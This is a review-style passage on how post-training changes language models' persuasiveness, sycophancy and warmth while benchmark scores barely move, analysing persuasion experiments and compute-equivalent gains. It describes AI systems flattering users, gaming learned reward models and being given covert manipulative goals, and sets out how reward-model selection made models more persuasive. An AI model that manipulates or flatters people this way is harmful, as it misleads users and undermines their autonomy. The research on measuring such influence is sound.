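# Post-training and the gap between social and technical capability in language models

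## Training stages and the two kinds of capability

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In the first and usually larger phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a vast body of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model responds, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or keeps a lonely person company. Developers mostly judge the result by benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with checkable answers. A smaller line of research studies how much talking to a model changes what people believe, feel or do. Several experiments in this research suggest that post-training can change this influence considerably while benchmark scores barely move. If so, the scores are a poor guide to how much a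 model influences its users.

### What each stage learns from

During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in a text. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more likely. The text itself supplies the correct answers, and nobody labels passages as true, kind or convincing. The result is a base model, which has what *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls "knowledge without behavior". Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering.

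The rest of this section uses Amazon's Rufus-Air as its example because its developers published the recipe stage by stage. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, took a public base model with 106 billion parameters and began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text is now about nine million example conversations, and only predictions of the assistant's side count toward training. SFT can teach technical skills as well as manners. The resulting model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 84.2% for the vendor's finished version of the same base model. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, it scored 68.2%, compared with 73.9% for the vendor's version.

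Reinforcement learning can reward good answers that appear in no training example, which imitation cannot do. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the answer against a set of tests. The reward is 1 or 0. Chang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each reasoning problem and judged each answer against the others in its group. They dropped problems that the model never solved or nearly always solved, since a group of identical rewards gives no training signal. The reasoning stage raised the GPQA score from 68.2% to 73.5% and lowered the AIME score by less than the value of one problem. A coding stage raised the score on a set of programming-contest problems from 68.6% to 75.9%. Four further stages trained the model to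 follow instructions and use tools.

No program can check whether a reply is tactful or pleasant to read. For qualities like these developers train a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each response a number r such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model gives replies A and B equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A scores 2 points higher, people should prefer it in about 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The penalty is there because a learned score is easy to game,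 and a model optimized hard enough can find replies that score well but that nobody likes.

Chang and colleagues ran RLHF last to shorten the time the model spent training on a reward it could game. They used an existing open reward model and 75,815 prompts. This stage, which trains on approval, raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard open-ended prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the checkable benchmarks they monitored, in mathematics and instruction following, moved by at most 1.3 points. Another language model judged the open-ended replies, so the win rates don't directly measure how people react.

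Developers choose the order of the stages, and some leave stages out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning, with no stage for checkable answers. Human raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers who train models for reasoning and agent work now often train on checkable answers and, according to *What Broke & Why*, skip preference training.

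### Best-of-k selection

A reward model can also steer replies without any further training of the model that writes them. In best-of-k selection, the generating model drafts k candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the person sees only the one with the highest score. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which a model had argued for a political position. It predicted, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the conversation would end up being. At each turn, the generating model wrote 12 candidates, or 20 in a later experiment, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

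Hackenburg and colleagues list this selection method among their post-training methods, although the generator's weights never change. There is a fair case for doing so, because the reward model was trained on evidence of what persuades people, and its ranking decides every reply that the person reads. RLHF against the same scores would also make high-scoring replies more likely. Selection achieves part of that shift at the moment of use, but it requires generating k times as much text. If the candidates are independent draws, the chance that the reply sent is in the top tenth of what the generator would write, by the reward model's ranking, is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 72% for 12 candidates and 88% for 20.

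Selection can only choose among replies the generator writes, and it achieves little when those replies are similar. It also leaves the generator unchanged, so a benchmark run on the generator alone gives the same score before and after the selector is added. A persuasion gain from best-of-k therefore belongs to the generator and selector together, and it is weaker evidence of what training does inside a single model than a gain from RLHF would be.

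### Three strands of social influence

Social influence skill is the ability to use conversation to change what people believe, feel or do. Researchers have measured three aspects of it using quite different methods.

Persuasiveness is the ability to change a person's views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies published up to October 2025, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, and requires that it be measured by outcomes in people. In the typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after a conversation. The effect is their average rating minus that of a control group that had no such conversation. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 59, the effect is 9 percentage points.

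Agreeableness is the tendency to side with the person. Its harmful form is sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested for sycophancy by adding a false belief to a factual question, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. The increase in wrong answers shows how much the false belief sways the model.

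Rapport is the quality of coming across as warm or understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small, older language model, to estimate how probable a text is after the words "The friend said" and dividing that by how probable it is after "The stranger said". A higher ratio means the text is more like talk between people who are close.

Of these three procedures, only the persuasion experiment observes a change in a person. The other two record properties of the model's text, so it takes a separate study to find out whether agreement makes a user more certain or makes them feel understood. The strands also need not increase together. A good persuader must sometimes contradict the person it is talking to, which a sycophantic model fails to do. "Social influence skill" is a convenient heading, but a result for one strand cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

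A model may be able to influence people without understanding them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game to distinguish the two abilities. A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target starts out preferring C because it lacks some of the facts. It would choose B if it learned all of them, and A only if it learned just two particular facts. To win, the persuader has to know what the target knows and values, and then disclose facts selectively. The persuader could see this information about the target in one condition and had to ask for it in the other.

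OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was tested on persuading a bot that responded only to relevant facts. It did very well when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. With human targets, though, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on rhetoric and similar means that don't require a model of the listener's mind. Newer models may well plan better than o3, which dates from 2025. Still, o3's results are enough to show that a model can influence people without scoring high on a test of understanding minds.

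### Ability and willingness

Ability is how much a model persuades people when it tries, and willingness is whether and under what circumstances it tries. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) measured only willingness. Its test counts a model's attempts to persuade a simulated listener on topics that include harmful ones such as radicalisation, whether or not the attempts would have convinced anyone.

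*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, ran experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The study gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, with explicit orders to use manipulative techniques in one condition and without them in another, and compared both with a group that only read information cards. For the same conversations, it counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages (its propensity) and measured changes in what participants believed and did (its efficacy). The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the changes, so counting manipulative cues is not a substitute for measuring their effect.

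The same distinction between what a model can do and what it does by default applies to persuasion, sycophancy and warmth. In persuasion experiments, the model is told to persuade, so the results come close to measuring its ability, provided it complies fully. The sycophancy test measures default behavior, since it includes no instruction to agree, and almost any current model could agree with its user if told to. Much the same is true of warmth. Post-training that makes a model more agreeable or warmer may therefore change its default behavior without adding a new ability, so the word "skill" fits persuasiveness better than the other two.

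### Technical capability as benchmarks measure it

Technical capability means performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and similar tasks with checkable answers. No single test covers the range, and models soon reach the ceiling of most of them, so researchers combine many into an index. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. In the formula that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

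σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

with the same σ as in the reward model. C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145 on the index, show what the slope does: a model that climbs from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on the flatter one and from 25% to 72% on the steeper one. The units are arbitrary, fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

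One number can summarise so many tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. But Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that no single number really captures what a model can do. They found that Claude models did better on a software-engineering benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse at recognising places from photographs.

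None of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list as inputs measures influence on people. They range from school arithmetic to computer security, and the closest is a creative-writing test that graders mark against a rubric. Epoch also leaves out Elo rankings, which leaderboards often build from users' votes, because its formula works only with scores between 0 and 1.

### The argument in four premises

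With both kinds of capability defined, the argument runs as follows.

1. Post-training raises social influence skill.
2. It does so by more than added scale would, scale being the size of pretraining in effective compute.
3. It does not raise technical capability in step.
4. Benchmark scores do not register the difference.

Therefore a model's social influence skill can be out of step with its measured general capability.

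The conclusion is only about what can happen, and the first and third premises are nearly enough to support it. The second premise bears on whether capability is a decent guide to influence in practice. It would be if scale outweighed post-training, because the larger model would then nearly always be the more influential one. The main evidence against this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training differed more in persuasiveness than their fitted trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

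The third premise is plausible if it covers only training that aims at people's reactions, such as RLHF, fine-tuning for warmth or a reward model for persuasion. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models for warmth, scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same in four of them, and the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The premise is false as a claim about all post-training, because Rufus-Air improved on science questions and programming problems through post-training, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers is meant to produce such gains.

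The absence of persuasion from the list of benchmarks is not enough to support the fourth premise. A test can predict something it does not measure, and the 0.68 correlation between unlike benchmarks is a reason to suspect that the index might also predict influence. Checking this requires data on models that have scores for both.

The argument allows for a gap in either direction. A developer who rewards persuasion or warmth may end up with a model that is more influential than one would expect from its benchmark scores. The model may be less influential than expected if the developer skips preference training and spends the whole post-training budget on mathematics and code.

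## What it means for social and technical capability to diverge

To call a model more influential than expected, one needs an expected level to compare it with, and other models can supply it. Imagine that researchers have measured both kinds of capability in a few dozen models. They plot each model's social score S, say its persuasive effect in percentage points (pp), against its general capability G, and fit a straight line:

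S = a + bG + e.

Here a is the intercept, and the slope b is the number of points of S that go with one extra point of G. Divergence means the residual e, which is a model's vertical distance from the line. A model with e = +2 pp persuades people by 2 pp more than models of its general capability usually do.

G can be an index such as the ECI, or it can be a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computed a general factor to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The paper rescaled the scores on each of 12 benchmarks to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. For chat models, this sum captured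 70.8% of the variance.

The line can also show whether a change in post-training causes divergence. If the change moves a model's scores by ΔS and ΔG, it causes divergence when ΔS − bΔG is not zero. Suppose b is 0.2 pp per index point, and new post-training raises S by 3 pp and G by 2 points. The line predicts a social gain of only 0.4 pp, which leaves 2.6 pp unexplained. If training on mathematics instead raised G by 10 points and left S unchanged, the result would be −2 pp, and the model would drop below the trend even though it was no less persuasive than before.

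Part of any residual is noise, because a persuasion experiment only estimates S. Errors in measuring G flatten the fitted slope, so the line predicts too small a social gain for a given technical gain, and the divergence looks too large.

Divergence also depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against pretraining compute, so the difference of 3.50 percentage points between their two versions of GPT-4o is a divergence from compute. The more persuasive version may also have scored higher on benchmarks. With the invented slope of 0.2 percentage points per index point, it would have to score 17.5 index points higher to account for the whole difference.

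*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) instead compares each of a model's abilities with that model's own average. This works for deciding which jobs to give a model. But if every model were stronger in language than in mathematics, every profile would be uneven even though no model was unusual. The residual is the better measure here because the question is whether benchmark scores mislead people about influence.

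### The outlier, the slope and the correlation

The claim that social and technical capability have diverged could mean that one model lies off the trend relating the two, that the trend is flat, or that the two are uncorrelated across models. The four-premise argument requires only the first of these.

A flat trend means that b is close to zero, so more capable models are hardly more influential. The correlation r describes how tightly the models cluster around the line, and it is related to the slope by

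r = b × SD(G) / SD(S),

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If b is exactly zero then so is r, which is probably why people confuse the two claims. Otherwise they can differ widely. If S rose by exactly 0.01 pp per index point in every model, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet a 10-point gain in capability would bring only a tenth of a percentage point of persuasion. A steep line with widely scattered models has a low correlation. Ren and colleagues keep slope and correlation apart for safety benchmarks too, and regard a benchmark as easiest to misuse when both are high.

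The correlation can also be high when one model is far from the line. For example, 20 hypothetical models might lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 10 points in G and therefore 2 pp in S. Adding a model of average capability that is 4 pp more persuasive than the line predicts lowers the correlation only to 0.92, even though that model is as persuasive as the line would predict for a model 20 index points more capable.

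With ordinary scatter instead of one outlier, the typical residual is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of S, or 44% of the standard deviation when the correlation is 0.9. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the math scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. Even for these tests, the typical residual is 58% of the standard deviation. Residuals are also not always random. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports clusters of related residuals among technical benchmarks after the general factor is removed.

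### Finding a common unit

The residual can be calculated without a common unit because b converts index points into percentage points. But a common unit is needed to tell whether post-training raised persuasiveness more than technical capability. A 3 pp gain in persuasion is a shift in people's average agreement, while a 3-point gain on a typical benchmark means three more correct answers per hundred questions. The size of the first gain depends on how firmly people hold their views on the chosen issues, and the size of the second depends on how many questions the model was close to answering correctly. Benchmarks don't share a unit with each other either, as the flatter and steeper ones in the ECI example showed.

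The simplest remedy is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of that score across models. Suppose the standard deviations in the invented example are 2.5 pp for S and 10 points for G. The gain of 3 pp is then 1.2 standard deviations, and the gain of 2 index points is 0.2. But this unit depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding tiny, weak models widens the spread and makes every gain look smaller.

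In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) instead used pretraining compute as the common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a change in post-training. If a model trained with compute C scores higher after the change, and a model without the change would need an estimated compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C.

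Often the data give only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a trained verifier picked one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

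There is a formula for cases where the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Let β be the gain per order of magnitude of compute and Δ the gain from post-training. Multiplying compute by a factor F raises the score by β log₁₀F. Setting this equal to Δ gives

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ/β).

Davidson and colleagues used the same reasoning for a verifier trained with feedback on every step of a solution, not just the final answer. The feedback raised the score by 8 points. A 200-fold increase in compute had raised it by 20 points, or about 8.7 points for each tenfold increase, so the feedback improved the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(8/8.7), or about 8.

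The formula can be applied separately to S and G. Suppose, in the invented example, that ten times the compute raises S by 1.5 pp and G by 7.5 points. The 3 pp social gain is then equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute, and the 2-point technical gain to a 1.85-fold increase. These figures give the same residual as before, 1.5 × log₁₀(100/1.85) ≈ 2.6 pp. The two methods agree only if the line across models reflects scale alone, so that b = 1.5/7.5. Real samples mix models with different post-training, so their fitted slope may differ from this ratio.

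The compute-equivalent gain for one model can vary greatly depending on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning and RLHF gave InstructGPT a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 as measured by human raters' preferences, but found no gain on many language benchmarks. They consider the preference figure too optimistic because RLHF had optimized the model for those preferences.

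### When compute-equivalent gain breaks down

The formula is very sensitive to β. An improvement of 3 pp is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute if β is 1.5, and to a ten-billion-fold increase if β is 0.3. The second figure mainly reflects how little compute helps with the task. If β is zero, no amount of compute gives the same improvement, so the equivalent increase is undefined. If β is negative, the result is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues say this of one of their estimates for prompting models to reason step by step. On one benchmark, the larger of two models did worse than the smaller, and the formula gave a compute multiplier of 0.05, as if the prompting had done harm.

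Poorly trained large models cause a milder version of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting using Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. Their estimates were above 9 on several tasks. With models that were probably better trained, the estimates were between 1.2 and 2 on every benchmark except the one just described.

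The formula also becomes unreliable when the equivalent model would be far larger than any that researchers have measured. Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. The PaLM models used to estimate β spanned a 67-fold range of compute. Yet when Minerva took a majority vote among its own answers on a hard mathematics benchmark, the formula gave a gain equivalent to a factor of 1,200,000 in compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight line doesn't fit the true relationship. The same problem can affect estimates for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' fitted trend rises by 1.59 pp per order of magnitude of compute, which makes the 3.50 pp difference between their GPT-4o versions equivalent to a factor of about 160. A model that large would have about 13 times the estimated compute of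 the largest one they tested.

### Hidden skills, new styles and refusals

The definition looks only at scores, and a score can change for reasons that few people would call a change in skill.

Post-training may bring out a skill the model already had. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate elicitation, which makes behavior within the model's reach more likely, from creation, which extends that reach. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so by reach they mean what it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling and search. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model mainly elicits. For two possible replies A and B, the ideal result of such training satisfies

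ln[q(A)/q(B)] = ln[p(A)/p(B)] + [R(A) − R(B)]/λ,

where p is a reply's probability before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward and λ the weight of the penalty. Say the original model writes a dull reply B 50 times as often as a persuasive reply A. If A's reward is higher by 5λ, A ends up about three times as likely as B. The measured persuasive effect could jump, though the model was able to write A all along.

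Li and Liu suggest testing for elicitation by sampling the original model many times. If the behavior turns up among the samples, training has only made it more common. Best-of-k selection counts as elicitation by this test for single replies, because the generator wrote every candidate. The test is harder to apply to whole conversations. The chance that a generator would by luck write the best of 12 possible replies seven times in a row is about one in 36 million, so selection at every turn may lead to conversations that the generator would practically never produce alone.

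Under the residual definition, bringing out a skill the model already had still counts as divergence, because S measures the model's effect on people under given conditions. That seems right for judging how influential a released model is. It is less useful for judging what a determined user could get out of the model, since the skill was there before that training and the earlier S was an underestimate of it.

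A change of style can also move either score. If people find a reply more convincing because it is shorter or more confident, the rise in S should count. But a new style can raise the GPT-2 measure of warmth without affecting any reader. On the technical side, a model may gain points just by learning to put its answer where the grading program looks for it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use toy models to show that learning a format produces a brief early improvement distinct from learning the task. Conversely, if a model loses the expected format and G drops by 5 points as a result, with b at 0.2, its divergence appears to rise by 1 pp even though its influence stays the same.

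Refusals weaken the link between score and skill more than anything else. Suppose a model shifts opinion by 10 pp when it tries to persuade, and further training makes it refuse in 40% of conversations. If the refusals move nobody, its average effect drops to 6 pp. With G unchanged, that is a divergence of −4 pp. Whether the model has lost any skill depends on what it means to have a capability, the subject of Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Under the distinction between ability and willingness drawn earlier, the model has become less willing to persuade but no less able. A persuasion study can show this by reporting both the refusal rate and the effect in conversations where the model complied. It should compare the same issues before and after training, since a model may refuse mostly on the issues where people are easiest or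 hardest to persuade.

A model that refuses every time leaves no such conversations to analyse. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical if one compares only what models do. They propose measuring how much a model has to learn before it shows the skill:

excess description length = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The sum estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data. Teaching a new skill takes more data than bringing back a suppressed one, which may need little.

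*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that restricts the training instead. The researchers update only a random fraction of the model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and divide the resulting score by the score from updating all of them. They compare this ratio with the ratios for models of similar size that they believe lack the behavior. If the refusing model learns persuasion much more readily than these controls do under the same restriction, it probably had the skill already.

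## Persuasiveness: gains from post-training and gains from scale

The argument's second premise is that post-training raises social influence skill by more than added scale would. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for persuasiveness, where the test compares the gain from a change in post-training with the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both in the same kind of conversation and concluded that post-training and prompting are likely to matter more than scale for the persuasive power of current and near-future AI. Their data support this for the next step up in scale, but not for the whole range of models they tested.

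### Three experiments on British adults

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study included 42,357 people, many of whom joined more than one of its three experiments, so the participant counts for the experiments add up to 76,977. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about one political issue and explained their view in writing. Most then discussed the issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten, and the average was seven turns, or about nine minutes. They then rated the same statements again. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation.

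The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to a control group or to a conversation with a particular model using a particular strategy, so differences between the groups' final ratings are effects of the conversations. The models argued for a politically balanced set of positions on 707 issues. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates in different groups. The main results held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

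A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 2.9 percentage points more than a 200-word message it wrote, which shifted them by 6.1 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced available in May 2025. To separate the effect of scale from differences in developers' post-training, the researchers gave ten open base models from the Qwen and Llama families the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 chat conversations with no persuasive purpose. Differences in persuasiveness among these chat-tuned models should therefore come from pretraining. The remaining models were developer-tuned, meaning the researchers used them as released by companies such as OpenAI.

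### The return to scale

For the open models, effective compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of pretraining tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its effective compute is roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The figure for the smallest model is 7.2 × 10²¹. Companies do not publish parameter and token counts for closed models, so Hackenburg and colleagues used Epoch AI's estimates and, for GPT-4.5, remarks by industry insiders that it had taken about ten times the compute of GPT-4.

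They then fitted a straight line to persuasive effect against the logarithm of compute. Across all models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). For the chat-tuned models alone, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25).

Among developer-tuned models, the slope was only 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85). A direct comparison suggests that this is flatter than the slope for chat-tuned models, by 1.39 pp (0.11 to 2.72). But the interval for the developer-tuned slope includes the pooled estimate of 1.59 as well as zero, so the result does not rule out that scale still matters for the most advanced models. There were only seven developer-tuned models, most with estimated compute and all with their makers' own post-training, which makes the effect of scale hard to isolate. For example, Grok-3's estimated compute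 is 12 times that of GPT-4o, and the pooled trend predicts a 1.7 pp gain from that difference. Grok-3 was 0.4 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 2.7 pp less persuasive than the March 2025 version.

A straight line may also overstate how much scale adds among the larger models. From the smallest Qwen model to Qwen1.5-7B, the persuasive effect rose from 1.24 to 5.44 pp, or about 3.1 pp per order of magnitude of compute. Between Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 405B, it rose to 8.70 pp, or about 1.4 pp per order of magnitude. These rates are rough because each depends on just two models. A curved fit predicted the chat-tuned results slightly better than the line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it.

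### Training for persuasion

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make models more persuasive. They fine-tuned two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Separately, they used the reward model described earlier to pick the best of 12 candidate replies at every turn. They also combined the two methods. The table shows the persuasive effect of each version in percentage points, relative to the control group.

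| Model | Neither method | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Averaged over both models, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points (1.89 to 2.75). Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which could easily be chance. The upper end of that interval makes a large benefit from this kind of fine-tuning unlikely.

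The table also compares the effects of post-training and scale. The 8B model with the reward model was more persuasive than the 405B model without it, even though the 405B model took about 50 times as much compute to pretrain.

The reward model had a much smaller effect on developer-tuned models. In the second experiment it made no measurable difference to them (−0.08 pp). In the third, where it chose among 20 replies, it added 0.80 pp. The precision-weighted average was 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05).

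A simple formula shows what selection can achieve. If the candidates' scores and their real persuasiveness both follow normal distributions, then

gain per reply ≈ m_k × c × s,

where s is the standard deviation of real persuasiveness among the candidates, c is the correlation between reward score and real persuasiveness, and m_k is how many standard deviations the best of k scores lies above the mean on average. For 12 candidates m_k is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87. The extra candidates should therefore have increased the gain by only about 15%. That is too little to explain the jump from −0.08 to 0.80 pp, but the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain it.

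The spread s probably matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. If so, the gains from different kinds of post-training don't simply add up, and selection helps a model less if it already persuades well.

### Where the 51% comes from

The abstract puts the gain from post-training at "as much as 51%". The accepted manuscript does not identify the comparison behind this figure, but it matches the result for Llama 8B, where the reward model raised the persuasive effect from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as a rise from about 6 to 9 pp, which made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Adding supervised fine-tuning brings the increase to 53%, slightly above the maximum given in the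 abstract.

The percentage is high partly because the 8B model started low. The same method gave an increase of 28% for the 405B model and about 6% for developer-tuned models.

A 51% gain from post-training cannot show that scale has the smaller effect, because some increases in scale produced larger percentage gains. In the first experiment, Llama 405B was 66% more persuasive than Llama 8B (8.70 against 5.24 pp) after identical chat-tuning. The difference between them shrank to about 2 pp in the second experiment, which used a much wider set of issues.

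### The gains in units of compute

The compute-equivalent gain, 10^(Δ/β), is the factor by which compute would have to increase to match a post-training gain of Δ, where β is the corresponding slope measured above. For the reward model on the Llama models, it is 10^(2.32/1.83), or about 18. The table lists this and other comparisons, with the range obtained by setting β to either end of its 95% interval.

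| Change | Gain (pp) | β (pp) | Compute equivalent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, chat-tuned Llama models | 2.32 | 1.83 | 18× | 11× to 43× |
| Reward model, developer-tuned models | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.5× | 2× to 4× |
| March 2025 GPT-4o over August 2024 GPT-4o, all conditions | 3.50 | 1.59 | 160× | 44× to 1,900× |
| The same two versions, without the reward model | 3.15 | 1.59 | 96× | 30× to 880× |

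The ranges are wide even though they leave out the uncertainty in the gains themselves and in the choice of slope. For the two GPT-4o versions, one could argue for the developer-tuned slope of 0.32 pp. That would make 3.50 pp equivalent to an 87-billion-fold increase in compute, which is meaningless because the slope may be zero.

The last two rows qualify the claim that the difference between the GPT-4o versions is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, which is 3.19 pp on the fitted trend. The 3.50 pp difference comes from all the conversations in the third experiment, including those in which the reward model chose the replies. Without those conversations, the difference is 3.15 pp, almost exactly the predicted gain. Either figure is still about twice the predicted gain from a tenfold increase.

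### Scale over the whole range

The chat-tuned models span about 3.7 orders of magnitude of compute. At 1.83 pp per order of magnitude, that range corresponds to a persuasion gain of about 6.8 pp, nearly twice the largest post-training gain in the study. The measured difference between the smallest and largest of these models was slightly higher, at 7.5 pp. Scale therefore accounts for more of the variation in persuasiveness among these models than any post-training change the researchers tested.

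The study concludes that post-training has more to offer than scale for future gains at the frontier, and the relative costs support this. If the trend held that far, gaining another 6.8 pp from scale would take a model with about 5,000 times the compute of today's largest. A new reward model or a revised post-training recipe costs far less than even a tenfold increase in pretraining. However, the only method in the study that was designed for persuasion and worked added just 0.63 pp to the developer-tuned models. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the two versions of GPT-4o.

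Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on the size of the increase in scale. A better post-training recipe can add more persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in compute, but it has not been shown to add more than going from a very small model to a very large one.

### A large judge behind a small persuader

Llama 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues infer from its improvement that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model that chose its replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which by the study's estimates used about 51 times as much pretraining compute as Llama 8B. The full system was therefore not small, and part of the improvement may have come from the reward model's scale.

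The reward model also raised the persuasive effect of Llama 405B, by 2.12 percentage points compared with 3.04 for the 8B model. Llama 405B had about as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, so the gain can't come only from a large model correcting a small one's mistakes.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from training on persuasion data, because GPT-4o might have been able to pick out the better arguments from a set of 12 without it. The experiment did not test an unmodified GPT-4o or a small reward model as the judge, so its results cannot separate the effect of the training from the ability GPT-4o already had. The training data also make the method hard to copy cheaply, because each conversation required a person to report how their opinion had changed.

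Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a likely lower bound on what the method can achieve, because their reward model only compared replies written under the same persuasion strategy. The strategies also differed in effectiveness, so a reward model that could choose between them would have more variation to select from.

### Two versions of GPT-4o, two versions of Qwen

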